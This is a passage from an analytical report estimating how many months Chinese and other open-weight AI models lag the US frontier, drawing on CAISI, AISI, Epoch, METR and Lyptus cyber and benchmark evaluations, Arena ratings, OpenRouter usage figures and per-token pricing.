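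The contrast between mathematics and agent tasks appeared before V4. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93.1% to 91.8%) but lower on SWE-Bench Verified (56.2% to 63.0%).

NIST also lists an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August 2026, and now calls the centre CAISSI.

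### Contamination and tuning

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where people post and discuss test questions. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark unaided but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions. It will score 70%, with 25 points from memory and 45 from the other three-quarters of the test. If the frontier took four months to rise from 60% to 70%, the model's measured lag will be four months too short.

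A developer can also tune a model to a known test without using any of its questions, by training on similar tasks or by trying several versions of the model and keeping the one that scores best. The model gets better at that kind of task, but its score overstates its ability at the wider work the benchmark is supposed to represent. *On Kimi K3* suggests that something like this may have happened with Kimi K3, and predicts that the model will do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Unpublished questions protect well against memorised answers but only partly against tuning, because developers usually know what kind of task a private test contains.

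In CAISI's table, DeepSeek's V4 drops from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, whose software tasks are unpublished. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini drops by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. If only DeepSeek had trained on the SWE-Bench Verified questions, V4 should have dropped more than GPT-5.4 mini. PortBench therefore seems to be a harder test that separates strong models better, and V4 seems to score poorly on it mainly because it is a weaker model. This is a rough check, and it can't rule out that both companies tuned their models to SWE-Bench Verified equally heavily. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public.

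Much of the difference between two months and eight must then come from which tests each side counted. A developer that has run dozens of benchmarks can report only the ones on which its model does well. CAISI reports that it committed to its set of tests in advance.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

A wider comparison from 2026 covers open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

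The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually one every five percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. On some benchmarks, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that no open-weight model reached until DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Each of those benchmarks contributed a gap of 4.3 months. The analysts counted the same pair of models only once per benchmark, even if they were first at several thresholds, which left about 110 datapoints.

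Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the analysts had to judge which datapoints to keep. If no one tested a strong open-weight model, a later one may appear to be the first to reach a threshold, which makes the gap look too long. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 reject each datapoint where a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly. They then overruled some of its decisions, always to restore a datapoint it had rejected. They published the data, the code and the reasons for each choice, so others can test how much the result depends on those choices.

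On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two kinds share no tests, which makes the common trend more credible. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models barely changes the result after July 2024, so it is also evidence about China.

The difference between public and private tests can't all be attributed to contamination, because the two groups measure different skills. The private tests include the research-level problems of FrontierMath, the puzzles of ARC-AGI and METR's long software tasks, while the public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. The analysts found the largest gaps in reasoning, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks are private, so it's impossible to tell whether the skill tested or the privacy of the questions matters. Many of the older public scores also come from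 developers, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Several other problems probably make the private gap look too long:

- People who run private tests often send their questions to outside hosting companies that promise not to store them, instead of to a Chinese developer's own service. A faulty setup at the host can lower an open-weight model's score.
- OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles have passed through the servers of companies that offer closed models. Any resulting advantage goes to the closed side.
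- Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones. The closed side therefore has more chances of a lucky score that crosses a threshold early.

The counting rule also makes both figures longer than the backward-looking lags used elsewhere in this field. When an open-weight model makes a large jump, it closes old gaps along with recent ones, and the rule counts them all. On ARC-AGI-2, a score in the forties for DeepSeek V4 Pro would close a gap of about five months with the closed models of November 2025 and a gap of eight or nine months with weaker models from the previous summer. V4's backward-looking lag on that test would be only five months.

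So eight to ten months is best read as the high end of how far open-weight models lag on private tests. The difference between the lags on private and public tests is more reliable, because the same counting rule applies to both. Epoch AI has also observed that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and the best open-weight model's deficit on the Artificial Analysis index quadrupled in October when the index gave private tests more weight.

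### Objections to CAISI's figures

Outsiders can't judge whether PortBench's tasks are sensible or its scoring is fair, because as of May CAISI had published only a short description of it, with a promise of more. Such secrecy is hard to avoid in a held-out test. Outsiders can check most of the other results, since seven of the nine benchmarks are public and anyone can download V4's weights. A university with enough hardware could, for example, repeat the cyber test on which V4 had its largest deficit.

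The ARC Prize Foundation's official ARC-AGI-2 scores for American models provide another check on CAISI's results. The official scores are 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, both roughly six points higher than CAISI's. CAISI averages the tasks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but its version of the test clearly didn't inflate the American companies' scores.

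CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the unpublished questions leave its control only when it tests American models. This would bias the results only if a company kept the questions and trained on them. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also used versions of the American models without some of the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it makes the American models look somewhat more useful for cyber work than the versions on sale.

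The US government has an interest in the outcome. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and according to NIST, President Trump has tasked it with collaborating with leading American developers. Its first report on a Chinese developer, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Readers have reason to be wary, especially of how CAISI presents its findings. One chart in the V4 report exaggerates the contrast by showing the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 trails. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the full set of tests, including the mathematics contests on which V4 did well.

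CAISI took several steps in its testing that helped the Chinese models. It used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommend and confirmed that it could reproduce some of their published scores. In mathematics, it gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also published results that were awkward for American companies, such as V4's lower cost on most tests. Bias could still enter through the choice of benchmarks, although the change of tests between May and July seems to have made China's lag look shorter. An advance commitment to particular tests is convincing only if outsiders can see it, so CAISI could resolve this concern by publishing its list of tests before each evaluation.

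The small number of benchmarks is a more serious weakness. CAISI gives V4's score a 95% interval of 28 points either way. The frontier rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month, so 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. But that interval covers only chance variation on these particular tasks, and a different set of tests could easily change the estimated lag by a month or two. The GLM-5.2 assessment is some evidence of this. CAISI used two held-out tests in May and only one of them, PortBench, in July. Its results are therefore better evidence that developers' own comparisons are too favourable than that the lag is exactly eight months or exactly six.

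CAISI's cost comparison can also be criticized for its choice of models. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Excluding expensive models makes sense for testing whether an American company offers similar ability at a similar price. But it guarantees that V4 can't look dramatically cheaper per token, and it doesn't help a customer choose between V4 and GPT-5.5. The criticism is a good one, but it doesn't affect the lag in capability.

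Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that Kimi K3 has overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot described K3 as performing "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, as Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. CAISI's estimates for V4 and GLM-5.2 can't refute Fedasiuk's argument, because both models are older than K3. But K3 was 4.4 months behind on Epoch's index when it came out, and *On Kimi K3* gives a median guess of six months.

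In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber skills only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in that field. In December, AISI found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new cyber tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

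## Tests of cyber skill and long tasks

Kimi K3 was about four months behind the frontier on Epoch's general index when it came out, but government testers placed it well behind the best models in cyber skills. One likely reason is that cyber tasks are longer. Many benchmark questions need only a single answer, while a simulated attack on a company's network takes dozens of steps, and one mistake can make all the later steps fail.

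### Why length separates similar models

GPT-5.5's large advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro on single tasks grows on a job of several tasks that must all succeed. Even a small advantage matters if the job is long enough. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing a job of n steps is pⁿ. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. A test of 100 separate steps could easily show no clear difference between them, but the first model would have a 72% chance of finishing a 32-step job and the second 38%. For a 100-step job, the chances would be 37% and 5%.

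The same formula gives the length of job that a model can finish half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The answer is 69 steps for the first model and 23 for the second. The second model makes three times as many errors, so it can handle tasks only a third as long. A follower can therefore come within two points of the leader on short questions and still need a large improvement to match it on long tasks.

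Real work differs from this because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and some steps are much harder than others. But the security-testing company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge.

### AISI's estimate of the cyber lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail in this field, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag was longer on long tasks than on short ones.

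The 70 short tasks each tested a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty: 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, Opus 4.6 was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark places V4 between Opus 4.5 and the still older GPT-5, so it may have lagged by somewhat more than five months.

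The long task, called "The Last Ones", was a chain of 32 steps in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs, and its score was the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

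That stall only partly supports the compounding argument. If small random errors were the only cause, runs would end at scattered points along the chain. A model that keeps stopping in the same place has probably met a step it can't do. AISI notes that it can't tell from its data whether the model lacks cyber skill or the ability to sustain a plan.

From these results, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range seems to leave out AISI's own result on the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, no better than that of many models in 2025. The evidence that the lag is narrowing comes mainly from the short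 tasks.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. They also lack active defenders and alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. Outsiders can't check the 2025 figures, which come from internal tests, but AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks to keep the comparison with older models fair. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

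CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, while its overall score matched that of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged less in cyber skills than it did overall, but the reverse was true of Kimi K3, so the cyber lag is not consistently shorter or longer than the general one.

### Preparation time

The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to strengthen their systems, which AISI calls a "preparation time". The length of this lag became more important in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

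If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match the April jump between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether they would match it, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February or earlier, before the jump.

### How much the Kimi K3 test can support

Kimi K3, released in mid-July, was the first chance to compare an open-weight developer with the new standard. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and models earn credit for each milestone they reach.

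| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest milestone | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The 76% average for the leading models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If every step were equally hard, a 65% completion rate would require 98.7% reliability per step and a 10% rate would require 93.1%, so a difference of less than six points per step would be enough to produce this gap. The steps are probably not equally hard, though. At a constant 93.1%, Kimi K3 would have completed only about 12 steps on average, so it seems to have been more reliable than that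 on the early steps and less reliable on the later ones.

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's overall cyber score on CAISI's scale comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores cover more tasks and skills.

Even so, the gap with the leaders is too large to be bad luck. Kimi K3 never reached the highest milestone in 41 tasks, while a model that reached it on 7% of such tasks would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Its single completed run is much weaker evidence that it is better than a model with none, because a model that finishes the network 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is more believable because it appears in both the average step and the ExploitBench score.

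The test can't measure the lag in months because the testers did not match Kimi K3 to an older model of equal ability. It shows only that Kimi K3 ranked between GLM-5.2 and the newest American models, a range that covers several months of progress. It also doesn't show why Kimi K3 fell short. The Decoder suggests it was because Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, and those answers contain little advanced cyber work.

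Irregular found clearer signs of progress in Kimi K3, the first open-weight model it tested to solve any task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026. That suggests a lag of about half a year or less, but a first success is a low bar. By June, Claude Mythos 5 was solving 36.7% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Muse Spark, from the second-tier US developer Meta, scored zero. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on another Irregular suite of open-ended research on real software.

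### GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index

In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on that index.

The index applies a modified version of Epoch AI's general method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of them test how well a model can exploit a known weakness, and fewer test how well it can find one. Epoch had to collect many of the scores from developers' own reports. The index also includes AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, so any agreement between the two organisations' results is partly due to shared data.

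The jump in frontier capability in April makes this estimate hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Opus 4.6 came out a little over six months before GLM-5.3, and Mythos Preview a little over four. One would expect a lag of six to seven months for a model that has roughly matched Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview. The gap in capability between those two models is so large that a follower could improve a great deal beyond Opus 4.6 before its measured lag fell.

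Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 had closed part of that gap. In a study that Willison quotes, Anthropic's security team ran several models on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Z.ai's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show a larger gap on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%, but this is weak evidence of parity because Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated.

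### Measuring the length of tasks directly

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

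In June 2025, METR put the time horizon of DeepSeek's updated R1 at 31 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which was six weeks older, had a horizon of 92 minutes. The first model to reach R1's level was o1, with 39 minutes in December 2024, so R1's backward-looking lag was 5.7 months. METR likewise describes the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 as similar to the frontier of late 2024.

METR's estimate for R1 is very uncertain, with an interval of 13 to 64 minutes. If the other models' estimates are held fixed, the low end implies a lag of 11 months and the high end a lag of six weeks. The lag is probably less uncertain than that range suggests, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower every score. METR may also have underestimated the Chinese models, because it spent only about one working day adapting its setup to each, less than for some earlier models.

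Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November 2025 with a horizon of 58 minutes, which a commenter on *How far behind are open models* compares to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The first models with longer horizons were o3 and o4-mini, both released in April. That gives a lag of 6.7 months, the same as on Epoch's general index. Another second-tier developer, xAI, took the lead in July 2025, when Grok 4 set a record of 1 hour 49 minutes that stood until GPT-5 came out a month later.

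METR's update log runs to May 2026 but lists no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking. In January, METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and revised 53 of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes as a result, so Kimi K2 Thinking's old figure can't be compared with those of newer models. Testing the latest Chinese models would not entirely solve the problem, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

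### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

A follower's model can make up for lower reliability by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The forum user louismegatron applied this formula to METR's older data in *louismegatron's shortform* and concluded that, with two attempts, Chinese models would mostly have matched the leading American models of their time at a lower cost.

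The prices make this plausible. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. But repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one, and they don't help with tasks that a model never solves. Such tasks are common. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always solved about another third.

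On the simulated network, Kimi K3 would need ten runs to match the 65% chance of success that the best closed models have in one. In a real company, an early failure could alert the staff and make later attempts harder, so repeated attempts would help less than the formula implies.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to cyber tasks with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives time horizons of roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Horizons also depend on how much text a model can process during an attempt. GLM-5, the predecessor of the models above, was also 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, according to *Import AI 452*. If the trend is right, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long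 as the leaders could, because its lag equals one doubling time.

Lyptus then let GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with ten million tokens instead of two million. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the trend rate, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than GLM-5's entire lag. Part of the gain must come from the second try rather than the extra tokens. Still, giving one model a much larger budget in a comparison could easily hide the lag or double it.

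### Whether the studies agree

Counting from the first frontier model at or above the follower's level where the data allow it, the estimates are as follows.

| Follower | Released | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several open-weight models | January–September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber tests | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | METR, time horizon | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | METR, time horizon | 6.7 |
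| GLM-5 | Early 2026 | Lyptus, cyber time horizon | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6–7 |

Most of the 2026 figures lie between four and seven months, which is reasonable agreement for such different methods, but they don't agree on a trend. AISI has the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because only AISI used similar cyber tests on models from both years. Epoch's later estimate of a longer gap doesn't contradict this, because Epoch used a different mix of tests, which leans towards the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most.

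*How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a growing gap instead, but most of those benchmarks don't test cyber skills, and the analysis predates GLM-5.2. Both findings could be right if the gap widened during 2025 and narrowed in mid-2026, or if open-weight developers got closer in cyber skills but fell further behind elsewhere.

The results for GLM-5.3 also leave it unclear how much time defenders had to prepare after the April jump. In the Anthropic study that Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which is about four months older. That gap is near the short end of AISI's range, but the result comes from a single internal benchmark. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is at the long end of the range.

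## User votes, usage, prices and revenue

Users also judge models by voting for one answer over another and by choosing which models to use and pay for, but these choices give conflicting evidence about how close the second tier is. In blind votes, the best Chinese models nearly tie with the American leaders, and on one marketplace for developers, Chinese models overtook American ones in June 2026. Yet seven large Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

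### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote, as the investor Tunguz notes. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser drops the same number, with more points changing hands after an upset. Suppose model A has a 56% chance of winning and the system moves at most ten points per vote. A gains 4.4 points for a win and loses 5.6 for a defeat. If A wins 56% of its votes, the gains and losses cancel out and its rating stays the same.

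The best-known use of these ratings is in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The report described this as a 2.7% gap between the United States and China.

The 39-point difference means that Opus 4.6 should win about 56% of its votes against the ByteDance model. The difference is 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage depends on the zero point of Arena's scale, which is arbitrary, as Epoch's is. Arena starts every model at 1,000 points by convention. If models started at zero, the same votes would have produced the same 39-point difference, but it would have been 8.4% of the score.

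The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The 2023 gaps were differences in test scores, so they don't form a trend with the 2.7%.

A later list on Arena's site shows the best performers at each price. It must date from after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in late August 2026. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the ratings.

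| Model | Developer | Rating | Price per million tokens | Expected win rate of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1506 | $40 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1505 | $20 | 50% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 1500 | $3.50 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 1493 | $3 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 1475 | $0.21 | 54% |

Other Chinese models rank higher than GLM-5.3-Flash but are probably too expensive for this list. Kimi K3 had 1,485 points in July, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings*. In mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was eighth overall and Kimi K3 twelfth (0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions*).

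The near-tie at the top of the table is a reason to doubt that votes can separate strong models. Voters barely prefer Fable 5 to Opus 4.6, although it scores more than five points higher on Epoch's index, a gain that usually takes the frontier over four months. The top Arena rating also rose by only three points between March and this list. At that rate, GLM-5.3-Flash would need about five years to close its 31-point deficit, which is implausibly long for a model so close to the leaders on other measures.

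Voters judge what they can see in a short exchange, such as whether an answer is clear, pleasant and apparently correct. They can't easily check a long proof or whether a program will still work inside a large software project, and they can't see whether a model would stick to a plan for hours. Many requests are also easy enough that both models handle them well. If voters have no real preference in four cases out of five and choose at random, a stronger model that wins 80% of the remaining votes gets only 56% overall.

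Arena now has separate rankings for agents, web development and search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end development but only 11th overall. Voters can judge front-end code better than most programming because it produces the visible part of a website, but they still mostly see the result rather than the code.

### Who uses second-tier models

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Chinese open models had 1.2% of this traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at one point in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* puts the main Chinese models' share at roughly 10% in early January 2026 and 36% in late April. By early June, Chinese models had overtaken American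 ones (Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026)).

The apparent fall between 2025 and January may come from different ways of counting. But large swings are plausible on OpenRouter, because its customers have no contract with any one developer and can easily switch models. Digital Today reported that in the week to 15 June, DeepSeek V4 Flash handled 4.63 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the total, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked 13th. A month later, Chinese models held the top five places.

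These figures are not shares of global use, despite the ARY News headline. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer or a large cloud provider. UK Investor Magazine estimates that marketplaces like OpenRouter together handle less than 10% of the world's tokens, so half of their traffic would be less than 5% of the world total.

The data also exclude most Chinese consumers. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's has 130 million, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users.

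Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic at the start of 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, and Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* describes Chinese models as especially strong and cheap for programming. Coding agents reread their own history at every step, so one agent running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions. Free previews also add to usage, and Digital Applied lists them among the reasons Chinese models are popular. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was at one time the most-used model while ranking tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

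Data from Vercel, an American cloud platform, cover a different group, mostly developers whose applications already have users. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but received less than 4% of the spending, Huxiu reports. This implies that an open-weight token cost at most about a tenth as much as a closed one. These shares include American open-weight models, so they don't measure China's share.

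Huxiu also describes a developer in Dallas who spends about $700 a month on AI. Of that, $500 goes to Claude and ChatGPT for difficult planning and checking work. The other $200 goes to MiniMax, Kimi and MiMo, which do about 90% of the tasks. The Chinese models' share is therefore much larger when measured by tasks than by spending.

Download counts favor the second tier because nobody can download Claude or Gemini. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that Alibaba's Qwen, with over 100,000 derivatives, was the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This is good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen. But these counts are a poor measure of usage, because a derivative may have no users and a company can download a model once and use it for years.

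All of these counts can easily miss some large users. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). People who use either product may not know that a Chinese model is involved.

### The Mozilla report

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, combined OpenRouter data, benchmark results and a developer survey in its *State of Open Source AI* report. The first edition, in July, estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned 4% of the revenue. Mozilla updated the report on 15 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model was then three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Those figures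 predate the October rebuild of the index, which widened the three-point gap to 12 points.

Mozilla also used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind. That is close to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, but METR's log up to May includes no Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so the agreement is weak evidence about the models of mid-2026.

Mozilla puts the survey's size at more than 950 developers, while *Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026) gives 1,494. The survey leaves out the many people who use AI without writing software. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Some of its findings nevertheless don't favor open models. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that businesses still prefer closed models because open ones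 are harder to deploy, support and govern.

### Price per token and cost per task

In August 2026, a million input tokens cost $5.00 with GPT-5.5 and $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Fortune (2026). That is a 36-fold difference, but V4 Flash is unusually cheap. Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. Closed American models can also be cheap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is within six points of Fable 5 on Arena at less than a tenth of the price.

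The price of a token is also a poor guide to the cost of a job. Developers charge one rate for text that a model writes, another for new text it reads, and a much lower one for "cached" text that it has already processed. CAISI used these prices per million tokens in May:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

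Reading a 2,000-token document and writing a 500-token answer would cost 0.52 cents with V4 and 0.38 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, making V4 39% more expensive. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and rereads 19.5 million from its history would cost $1.85 with V4 and $2.74 with GPT-5.4 mini, making V4 32% cheaper. In CAISI's tests, where the models also used different numbers of tokens, V4 was cheaper on most benchmarks but not all.

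V4's cost advantage looks far larger in AISI's tests, where it cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Much of the difference from CAISI's result comes from the choice of comparison model. AISI chose an American model with similar cyber skills, which happened to be an expensive flagship, while CAISI looked for a cheap American model with similar overall ability. AISI also found a much smaller saving for the stronger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, or 60% less.

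Prices can change within months. AISI estimated in July that processing 100 million tokens on its simulated network would cost $1.19 with V4. At CAISI's May prices, the same number of tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if every token had been cached input. On 17 August, DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging different rates at peak and off-peak times.

Both institutes calculated cost only for tasks that both models solved, which is a fair way to compare prices but leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a company pays an employee $20 to check each result. A model that costs $0.28 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each solved task costs $40.56, including checking. A model that costs $12.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $36.11 per solved task. The model with the lower price saves money when software can check the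 results automatically, as it often can in programming, or when the task is easy enough that the model rarely fails.

### Revenue

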